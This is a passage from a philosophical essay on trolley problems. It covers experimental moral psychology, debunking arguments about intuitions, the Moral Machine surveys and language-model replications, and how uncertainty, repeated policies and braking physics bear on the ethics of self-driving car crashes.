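The scans alone couldn't establish this, since activity in a brain area might accompany a verdict without causing it. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues later reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* (2009), Greene replied that they had ignored newer studies and confused his theory with his rough way of sorting the cases. Some of the newer studies provide better evidence. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with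 damage to a part of the frontal lobes needed for normal emotion were unusually willing to approve of harms like the push. A year later, Greene's group found that giving people a distracting task slowed their consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones.

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tried to find out what people react to by separating three features that normally go together in a push: being near the victim, touching him, and moving him with the force of one's own muscles ("personal force"). They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version of Footbridge. In every version, a man can save five workmen by sending a sixth, who is wearing a heavy backpack, down onto the tracks. Depending on the version, he uses his hands, a pole, a switch beside the victim that opens a trapdoor, or a similar switch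 far away.

Neither being near the victim nor touching him significantly changed how acceptable people found the act. Personal force did, because people rated using the pole significantly worse than using the nearby switch. Greene reports in *Moral Tribes* (2013) that, when asked for a yes-or-no answer, 31 per cent approved of pushing by hand and 33 per cent of using the pole, compared with 59 per cent for the nearby switch and 63 per cent for the distant one. People who expected Joe's action to turn out worse than the story described judged him more harshly, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers allowed for this.

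Another experiment tested whether personal force matters when the harm is a side effect. Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that will turn the trolley. In one version he knocks a man off by colliding with him, and in the other he deliberately pushes the man out of the way. People found the collision about as acceptable as turning the trolley in Loop, and the deliberate push less acceptable than either. The researchers then reanalysed ratings of nineteen dilemmas from an earlier study, on a scale where 1 means forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory:

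| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Personal force made an act seem worse only when the harm was a means. Using harm as a means also seemed worse without personal force, but by less. So people do respond to the distinction behind double effect, but much more strongly when somebody is shoving. Greene and colleagues call this influence of personal force a "normatively ugly bride" and ask whether philosophers who accept double effect because it feels right will accept it too.

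Their results also bear on the dispute about Loop. Marc Hauser had found that people approved less of turning the trolley in Loop than in a version where a heavy weight behind the man stops it. Greene's group found no such difference. They attribute Hauser's result to his wording, which called the man himself a "heavy object" in one version but not in the other.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries. They found the effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. The evidence that it interacts with intention was clear in Western countries but inconclusive elsewhere. The finding about distance is less secure. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports a newer study in which people were less willing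 to sacrifice someone they felt physically close to.

### The order of the questions

Philosophers used to answer experiments like these by saying that ordinary people are untrained and that experts would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read the cases. The order affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's.

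Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested experts under conditions that should have helped them do better. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one version of Footbridge, either the push or the trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 3.7 for Switch, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 5.3 for the push.

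People who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who had just judged the push rated it 4.2. The average rating for the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24 per cent of people rated the two cases equally bad when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when it came second.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally bad rose from 26 to 56 per cent when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers.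 The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that specialists are steadier. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy blog, notes that later studies confirmed these effects and suggests that philosophers' appeal to expertise may only have postponed the challenge to their judgments.

People who read Switch before the push case are more likely to end up judging the two cases differently from each other than people who read the push case first. Unless the order itself is morally relevant, some of these people are mistaken. A defender could say that the second answer is better informed, since someone who has just condemned the push may notice for the first time that the bystander in Switch also kills a man. But both groups have read the same two cases by the end.

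People in this experiment were fairly steady in condemning the push but much less steady about Switch, the case on which Thomson changed her mind. Yet philosophers have usually treated it as a firm starting point that turning the trolley in Switch is permissible, and looked for a principle to explain why.

### Real shocks and real money

All these people were judging imaginary deaths. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked participants to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and giving it to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they chose for the mice. Participants were twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone when they only had to imagine the choice.

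Critics pointed out that the researchers had compared what people said they would do with what they did, and had not asked them what was morally right. A person can think an act is wrong and do it anyway. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, Dries Bostyn, who led the study, calls research on hypothetical judgment "still crucial", though he thinks it may miss some of what determines real behaviour.

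In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) replaced the mice with people and used real, painful but safe shocks. Each of 794 participants could let two people be shocked or redirect the shock to a third person. This time, earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the choice moderately well. The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain.

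In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn quotes some of the participants' reasons. One participant spared the person sitting alone because the other two "have each other". Another did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim when fate had already decided who sat where. Neither reason fits neatly under consequentialism or deontology, and simply asking participants whether they would pull a lever would not have revealed these reasons.

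Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether people's answers to hypothetical trolley questions predicted their choices when real money was at stake. A trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and the person at the lever decided whose bonuses it destroyed. The 301 participants had all answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss in those earlier questions were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose it with real money. The link was weaker when he counted only the choices in which somebody had to lose a bonus either way.

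Dickinson's results fit poorly with a simple version of dual-process theory, in which careful thinking reliably leads people to consequentialist verdicts. He had scored the participants on puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer, a common measure of how readily people stop to think. High scorers more often minimized losses when real money was at stake. But in his earlier study of imaginary deaths, high scorers were less likely to be consistent utilitarians.

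### Greene's argument against the verdict on Footbridge

Greene thinks the psychology gives us a reason to change our moral views. His most direct argument is a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by showing that people hold it for a bad reason:

1. People condemn pushing the man largely because the killer uses personal force.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch.
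3. So people condemn the push largely for a morally irrelevant reason.
4. So their verdict is poor evidence that pushing him is wrong.

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Our emotional reactions are the automatic settings, and they work well where evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them by trial and error. They have had no such training with runaway trolleys, or with most of the moral problems that new technology creates. Greene recommends deliberate reasoning, the manual mode, for these problems, and he thinks that understanding our moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism.

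Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the brain scans and experiments give the argument's conclusion no moral support. The argument fails without step 2, which is a moral judgment that a philosopher could make without doing experiments. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, thanks Berker for forcing him to sharpen his arguments. Greene can accept that step 2 is a moral judgment, because hardly anyone disputes that judgment. Step 1 is the surprising part, and nobody could have established it without empirical research. Similarly, an employer who has been marking down applicants with foreign names needs a moral premise before she changes her decisions, but she also needs to learn that she has been marking them down.

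It is less clear how much the argument discredits. When no personal force is involved, about two people in five still condemn dropping the man through a trapdoor, far more than object to turning the trolley in Switch. In the reanalysis of nineteen dilemmas, people still rated harm as a means lower than harm as a side effect when nobody used personal force. Greene's experiments therefore give us good reason to think that the moral difference between pushing the man and turning the trolley is smaller than it feels, but they don't show that there is no difference.

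The argument also does not affect other constraints. Foot's judge can frame an innocent man without touching him, and most of us are still appalled. To dismiss that reaction, Greene would need his broader argument, which concerns new problems that culture has had no time to prepare us for, and framing the innocent is hardly new.

Consequentialists also rely on verdicts of their own. They believe that five deaths are worse than one and that a stranger's life counts as much as a friend's, and they cannot prove either. Greene can say that these beliefs survive reflection better, but a deontologist will claim the same for the belief that we must not use people. People who approve of the sacrifice also may not all be moved by impartial concern for others. Dickinson mentions earlier research in which people with "dark" personality traits, such as psychopathy, gave more utilitarian answers, perhaps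 because harming someone bothered them less.

### Königs's pessimism and Kamm's method

Greene mainly wants us to set aside the verdict on Footbridge, whereas Königs would set aside the verdict on Switch as well. Königs calls this the pessimistic solution to the paradox, since it gives up the search for a principle behind the verdicts. His main example is again the trapdoor case, where most people think Joe may not push the man but may drop him. Königs finds it very hard to imagine a moral difference between the two. Nobody knows for certain what makes people answer as they do, but he thinks we can already predict that we would consider the cause morally irrelevant. The long failure to find a convincing principle makes him more confident of this.

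He argues that if our verdicts are unreliable when a trolley threatens several people, they are probably unreliable when a car does, so we should begin with more general judgments instead. His examples include the judgments that killing a few people is more acceptable than killing many, that killing someone is worse than injuring them, and that people in cars must not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen a way of travelling that endangers others less.

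One reply is that trolley cases mislead us because they are artificial, and that we would judge realistic crashes better. Königs doubts this, since realism would add risk and uncertainty, which people handle badly. Another reply is that general judgments only summarize verdicts on cases, and so share their faults. He answers that even if this were true, very few of those cases would involve sacrificing one person for several, so bad verdicts on them would have little effect on the general judgments.

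Kamm would dispute his main example. She also condemns dropping a man into a tram's path by pressing a button, so she sees no difference between the push and the trapdoor that needs explaining. The majority's disagreement doesn't trouble her, because she has never thought that counting opinions settles moral questions. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she writes that responding to a complicated case means seeing the whole of it at once, that this often takes deep concentration, and that only a few people may be able to do it. Kamm would add that her idea of not subordinating one person to others makes moral sense on its own, unlike "don't use your muscles".

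This is a good answer to anyone who thinks surveys can refute a moral principle. But it depends on some people judging cases more reliably than the rest of us, and the obvious candidates have done badly when tested. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that they would not expect Thomson herself to change her answers with the order of the questions, but they haven't found any level of expertise at which order matters less.

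Their data are also a problem for Königs, because general judgments shift too. After presenting the cases, they asked whether harming one person face to face to help several is morally better than, worse than or the same as doing so less directly. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent said it was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. Non-philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect after reading about the push (60 per cent) than after the trapdoor (50 per cent), though the doctrine treats the two alike. In 2012 the order of the cases had also affected how many philosophers endorsed double effect, but the later study did not replicate that result.

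Since judgments at either level can be wrong, it seems better to ask how well each one holds up than to trust one level and discard the other. People's condemnation of the push barely changes with the order of the questions and appears all over the world, although some of its strength comes from the use of personal force. Little supports the belief that the push is *much* worse than the trapdoor.

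### What people want from cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a 2016 paper by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one of them, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

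The participants wanted other people to buy cars that minimized deaths, but preferred for themselves a car that would protect its passengers. They also disliked the government requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers to save more people. On a scale from 0 to 100, their typical likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

The researchers warned that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it put people off safer cars. But in 2016 hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car and nobody could buy one, so the participants could only predict their own behaviour. Bostyn's experiments give some reason not to rely heavily on such predictions.

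The Moral Machine was far bigger. Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that visitors to the website had made almost 40 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories. Each picture showed a car with failed brakes and two possible groups of victims. The researchers varied nine things:

- whether the victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their sex
- how fit they were
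- their social status
- whether they were crossing legally
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also favoured high-status people over low-status people, and spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. The weakest of the nine preferences was for letting the car stay on course. The distinction between killing and letting die, which philosophers have debated since Foot, hardly affected visitors' choices.

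The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents, which fell into three broad clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and respondents there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Respondents in the mostly Latin American Southern cluster had especially strong preferences for sparing the young and women, but a weaker preference than elsewhere for sparing humans over pets.

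These visitors found the website themselves rather than being selected to represent their countries, and many were young, educated men. The website also made them favor one group over the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating both groups equally, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, most people chose it when the groups differed in features such as age, sex or status. So a visitor who saved the executive and let the homeless man die may have picked between them only because the question required it.

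### Language models answer the same questions

Researchers have since put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 of them. Commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. Many models also gave some principles more weight than people do. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Zhijing Jin and colleagues, 2025) translated the dilemmas into more than a hundred languages and tested 19 models. How closely a model matched human preferences varied considerably with the language of the question.

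Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared models with people on a wider range of moral dilemmas and found that the models were more biased towards doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse the action they recommended. Developers have replaced many of the models in these three studies, so the exact figures will have changed.

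A language model's agreement with the Moral Machine results adds no independent support for the human verdicts, because the models learned from text that people wrote, some of it about this experiment.

### From what people prefer to what a car ought to do

John Harris (2020), in *The Immoral Machine*, opposes programming cars according to the public's preferences about who should die. As he describes the plan, researchers find out which deaths the public would prefer, tell buyers and manufacturers that the cars follow those preferences, treat this agreement as moral permission, and conclude that companies may program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris thinks every step fails. A click on a cartoon of a pensioner and a toddler records a reaction, but it doesn't show that the person has weighed reasons or would defend the choice to the pensioner's family. Harris doesn't think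 it carries any authority to decide who lives.

Awad and colleagues argued that even a rule all ethicists agreed on would be useless if the public rejected it and refused the cars, though they did not say that engineers should simply copy the survey results. Their argument makes the surveys evidence about what people will accept, and Harris's complaint about cartoons is weaker against this use of them.

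A large sample, such as the Moral Machine's 40 million decisions, can make a majority more trustworthy by cancelling out individual mistakes, but only if the people in it are already better than chance and do not share the same bias. A theorem due to the Marquis de Condorcet shows why their accuracy matters. Suppose 10,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 49 per cent chance, it will be wrong about as often. Königs denies that we are entitled to assume that people meet these conditions when they judge crash dilemmas, and he therefore doubts that the Moral Machine has much moral significance.

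A further difficulty is that the same people in the 2016 surveys approved of one kind of car and wanted to buy another. An engineer who wants to follow public preferences has to choose between what people approve of and what they would buy. Moral approval seems a better guide to what is right than buying intentions, which seem more useful for predicting sales.

The argument from acceptance needs only the second. Suppose that a rule favouring passengers would kill ten more pedestrians a year than an impartial rule, but that buyers would refuse the impartial cars, and that a thousand people a year would die as a result. A consequentialist should then prefer the rule favouring passengers. This reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but it would work equally well for any other prejudice. If enough buyers insisted on cars that spared executives before the homeless, a consequentialist should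 prefer those cars for the same reason. The argument also gives most weight to the people who can keep safer cars off the road by refusing to buy them. Pedestrians who object to the rule can't influence it in this way, even though the cars will be on the road around them.

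## How a road crash differs from a trolley case

The Moral Machine's pictures, like Foot's tram case, make clear who will die on each path. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) points out that this artificial set-up lets us think about doing and allowing harm without asking whether the trolley could stop in time or the driver could avoid the collision another way. Those are usually the most important questions on a real road.

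In 2016 Nyholm and Smids argued that the comparison between trolley cases and self-driving car crashes fails in three main ways. They said that the outcomes in a trolley case are known, while a crash involves risk. They also contrasted the one person who decides on the spot in a trolley case with the many people who program a car in advance. Finally, philosophers discussing trolley cases set aside questions of responsibility, which have to be addressed after a real death. Other critics have added that a car makes a long series of decisions, and that a company sells thousands of cars that all behave alike.

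### Probable outcomes

A self-driving car has to act on uncertain estimates of what is around it and what will happen next. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, notes that most car accidents kill nobody, and that a small change in the speed or angle of an impact can greatly change the injuries. She cites research in which a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. The people in danger also react, so a child in the road may freeze, or may leap back onto the pavement just as the car steers that way.

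Suppose a car that brakes in its lane will certainly hit a pedestrian, but slowly enough that she has a 3 per cent chance of dying. It could instead steer behind a parked van, where anyone hidden from view would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. If there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody is there, the expected number of deaths is 0.03 for braking and 0.02 for steering. If the chance is 10 per cent, the figure for steering rises to 0.04 and steering becomes the worse choice. The better choice therefore depends on the chance of a hidden pedestrian, which nobody can estimate that precisely and engineers partly have to guess.

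Uncertainty can also make it right to choose an option we know is not the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, yet she should obviously prescribe it. If a full cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.

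Braking in lane may be the car's version of drug A. After many crashes, an investigator with a complete record will be able to identify a steering movement that would have hurt nobody. It doesn't follow that the car should have made it, because the software could not distinguish that movement from others that would have killed someone.

### The decisions before the dilemma

Thomson's bystander arrives when the trolley is already out of control and makes one choice. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that a self-driving car never makes a decision of this kind. She models driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that has to keep acting without ever seeing its whole situation. It contains:

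- a set of states the world might be in, such as "there is a child behind the van" and "there is no child behind the van"
- a set of actions, such as braking gently or keeping the same speed
- the probability that each action will lead from one state to another
- the probability of each sensor reading in each state
- a reward, or a cost, for taking each action in each state

The agent cannot see which state it is in, so it keeps a probability for each and updates these with every new reading. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every such set of probabilities. The best policy has the highest expected value of

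r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Slowing down beside the van costs a second or two now. It can still be the best action, because if a child does run out, the slower car will have better options.

Developers rarely solve such a model exactly because the calculation is too big, and Roff admits that every shortcut gives up some guarantee of finding the best action. But her main point, which does not depend on the mathematics, is that most of what decides whether a pedestrian lives happens before anyone would call the situation a dilemma.

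The first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car did not involve a choice between two victims. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about a hundred metres away and could easily have stopped. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

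A more recent case is harder to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked hard, slowing from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that its model showed a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time.

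Waymo's comparison starts when the child appeared and assumes a human driver going at the same speed as the car. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects that calling a crash "unavoidable" often hides an earlier failure to slow down. A careful driver who sees children, double-parked cars and a crossing guard slows down before a child runs out.

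Waymo's figures show how much the robotaxi's speed before braking mattered. Under steady braking, a car's stopping distance is proportional to the square of its speed, so the distance in which the robotaxi slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have been enough to stop a car travelling at just under 16 (√(17² − 6²)). If the child had appeared at the same distance, a car going little more than one mile per hour slower would have stopped in time. This is a rough calculation, and nobody could fairly be expected to know beforehand that 16 was slow enough. But it supports Koopman's view that the choice of speed mattered more than anything the car could do in the last second.

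Koopman's argument is similar to Allen Wood's complaint that the real question about a trolley is how anyone let the situation arise. Both arguments are limited because good decisions can't always prevent such a situation. However carefully a car drives, another driver may swerve into its lane or a tree may fall in front of it, and every remaining path may then hurt someone.

### One policy for thousands of cars

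A human driver has perhaps a second to react, and courts make allowances for this, whereas the people who write a car's software have years. Davnall infers that they cannot plead haste, and that it may be irresponsible to release the cars before settling the question. The difference in time affects how much we may blame someone, but it is a weaker objection to trolley cases, because philosophers who judge the bystander also have years to think. They ask what he should do, not whether we should forgive him for panicking.

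A more important difference is that Thomson's bystander acts alone, while engineers, managers, lawyers, regulators and buyers all influence how a car behaves, and they want different things. One of them could follow a rule with a clear conscience but may still have no right to impose it on everyone else, which makes the choice partly political. The bystander in Switch is also in no danger. Thomson lets him turn the trolley on himself only in a later case with three options, whereas a car's programmers nearly always have to weigh risks to its passenger, who may have paid for it.

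Philosophy students sometimes ask whether the person who pushes the man off the footbridge would go to prison. Nyholm writes that the usual answer is to set the law aside and concentrate on what is right. Companies cannot set the law aside when their cars crash. Google accepted part of the responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility after a driver using its Autopilot system died later that year, and Uber offered Herzberg's family a settlement.

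The victims' own conduct can matter too. In most trolley cases everyone is equally innocent, but real crashes often start with somebody's recklessness. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both argue that a person who creates a danger through his own fault may have to bear more of the risk. The classic papers also touched on such questions. Thomson's case of the hospital patient picnicking on the disused track depends on what the Mayor had promised him. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White use these early discussions to distinguish people involved in a traffic situation from people who are not, such as someone sitting outside a café.

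A company's rule will apply every time one of its cars meets a similar situation, whereas the bystander in a trolley case will probably choose only once. Over many repetitions, a tiny shift in risk adds up to actual injuries. A Google patent describes a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. The self-driving car moves slightly away from the lorry and closer to the small car. No single manoeuvre is likely to hurt anybody, but over millions of miles people in small cars would have a few more crashes and lorry drivers would have a few fewer.

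A fault in a self-driving car's software, unlike one person's bad driving, can also recur in every car that runs it. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least nineteen times. All of Waymo's cars shared the faulty software, so the company had to recall it across a fleet of about three thousand.

Other road users also adapt when cars repeatedly follow the same rule. If pedestrians learn that a certain make of car will always swerve or stop for them, some will step into the road more readily, which changes the risks the engineers started with. This can't happen in a trolley case, because nobody on the track knows what the bystander will do.

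The safety of a whole fleet is measured statistically. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported around 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, and around 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance.

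The figures still have limits. Waymo's researchers made the comparison themselves, and they had to estimate how many minor human crashes go unreported. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The cars had driven mostly on city streets in places with mild weather, and very little on motorways. We cannot yet learn much about deaths from the figures. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per hundred million miles, so average drivers would have caused about one and a half deaths over the distance the Waymo cars had driven. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had a better than one in five chance of causing none.

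In October 2025 an interviewer at a TechCrunch conference asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. She replied, "I think that society will", and added that people at the company talk about when such a death will happen, not whether. Her answer was a prediction, but it is easy to hear in it the argument that a death is acceptable if the cars prevent many more.

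That argument is based on the fleet's outcomes. If human drivers would have killed a hundred people and the robotaxis kill twenty, a consequentialist will count eighty lives saved. But the twenty may be people whom human drivers would not have killed, and their families could repeat David's question to Taurek, "Worse for whom?" The best answer is that the cars had reduced nearly everyone's risk before anybody knew who would be killed, as the islanders' agreement with the coastguard did. This answer does not apply to people whose risk went up, and a citywide average cannot show whether there are any.

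### "Not going to happen"

People in the industry have often dismissed trolley cases as unrealistic. Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving transport, published a complaint that the "apparent obsession" with the trolley problem could distract people from what the technology can do for road safety. Companies have an interest in saying this, since discussing whom a car will hit could put off buyers. But two philosophers have made the objection more carefully.

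Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that a real crash may not be both unavoidable and controllable enough for the car to determine what it hits, as a trolley case requires. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot control what it hits, because when one part fails, others are likely to fail too. If everything works, a pedestrian might still appear in front of a car that can only swerve into a wall. At low speed the car can control which it hits, but the harms are unequal, because the wall will probably only injure the passenger while the car might kill the pedestrian. At a speed high enough for the wall to kill the passenger, the car may be unable to steer in time.

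Himmelreich presents this as a worry, not a proof, and it depends heavily on his choice of victims. A car at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian and still steer. If one pedestrian is ahead and another is to the side, the harms are equal in kind and the car has some control. He also rejects the simpler objection that such events are too rare to matter, because even rare events will happen over enough miles.

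Davnall argues from physics that a car with working brakes and no other vehicles around it should always brake in a straight line. Braking and steering both depend on the tyres' grip, and if together they need more grip than is available, the car skids. It then has even less grip, because a sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one. A car that steers hard must therefore brake less, so any collision happens at a higher speed. The car may also spin and strike something side-on, where it protects its passengers much less well. In research that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of dying in a 30 mph impact was 3 per cent from the front and 25 per cent from the side.

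Her argument may lead readers to overestimate how much braking a car loses when it steers. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A car that uses half its grip for steering still has √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87 per cent, left for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian ten metres ahead, and its tyres can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it also steers with half its grip, it is still travelling at about 27 km/h when it has covered the ten metres, but it has moved nearly 1.8 metres to one side, which may be enough to miss her. A real car would move somewhat less to the side because steering takes a moment to respond.

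Davnall's argument therefore depends more on skidding and on what the sensors cannot see. A person may step out of a shop, a group of three may hide a fourth, and the kerb may throw the car off course. To establish that swerving was better, the car would need information it cannot collect in time, or could collect only by tracking everyone in the street. These are good reasons to make braking the normal response, but weaker reasons *never* to steer, especially when the sensors show a clear gap. Waymo has published videos of its cars steering around people who suddenly fell or ran into the road.

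She acknowledges that her argument is also incomplete for crashes with several vehicles. If a lorry is coming head-on, stopping in front of it will not help much. If a tarpaulin blows across the road while a lorry is following too closely, braking hard may be more dangerous than driving through the tarpaulin.

Even where Davnall is right, she has not shown that a car needs no rule for crash dilemmas, because "Brake in your lane" is itself such a rule. She defends it because it carries the least risk, but it could be defended on other grounds. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve if that would put others at risk, even if the bystander should turn the trolley, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. Lawlor's argument would remain even if sensors became good enough to remove Davnall's worries about hidden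 pedestrians.

### Trolley cases as idealisations

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, is prepared to grant that no car will ever face a trolley case. He points out that the objection needs a further premise, that an imagined case is relevant to how we program cars only if cars will meet cases of that type. He compares this with rejecting the ideal gas law:

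PV = nRT

Keeling compares simplified moral cases to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No real gas is like this, but the law still roughly describes how real gases behave. Keeling thinks that a simplified case can similarly show which features of an act make it right or wrong, and that we can expect those features to matter in messier cases too.

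The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling replies with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which would mean that something else matters, such as the difference between doing and allowing harm.

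De Freitas could answer that a *main* goal need not be the only thing that counts. But the example shows how even an unrealistic case can help engineers find a problem before a car is on the road. An engineer who wrote "minimise total harm" into its software might never have considered that this could make the car ram somebody.

The comparison with physics is less reassuring than Keeling suggests. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, and they know that the law works badly at very high pressures, but there is no similar way to measure how much less accurate a moral principle becomes when we add risk, repetition and reckless victims. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* sets a fair test for critics: they must name the differences that prevent us from drawing conclusions about crashes, not just complain that the cases are unrealistic.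 Risk is the most likely such difference, and Nyholm and Smids regard it as a difference in kind.

Keeling answers that an expected value combines probabilities with values, and that trolley cases help us only with the values. We may learn from them, for instance, that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and an outcome can include whether a person was killed or allowed to die. We need to know the values whether or not there is any risk, since we cannot calculate an expected value without them.

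Davnall denies that we can separate the two so neatly. She borrows the legal scholar Barbara Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Workers sometimes die on large building projects. The city's decision is largely about how much to spend on safety, and how much risk it may ask the workers to run is itself a moral question. If we ask about outcomes first, the city seems instead to be exchanging a few lives for a lot of entertainment.

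A defender of Keeling can rightly reply that the city still has to know how bad a worker's death is. But Keeling's method works only if the badness of killing someone is a number that we can multiply by a probability. Many deontologists deny this, and risk raises a problem for them that is not apparent when outcomes are certain.

### What risk does to an absolute prohibition

Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives the killing would save. This rule is easy to apply in Transplant, where the surgeon knows that the young man is innocent and that the operation will kill him. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) applies the rule to a case where we are less sure. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can stop him only by shooting him. We may shoot if he is doing it deliberately, but the rule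 forbids it if he is innocent because he has no idea of the danger, and we do not know which is true.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers, and finds all of them unattractive:

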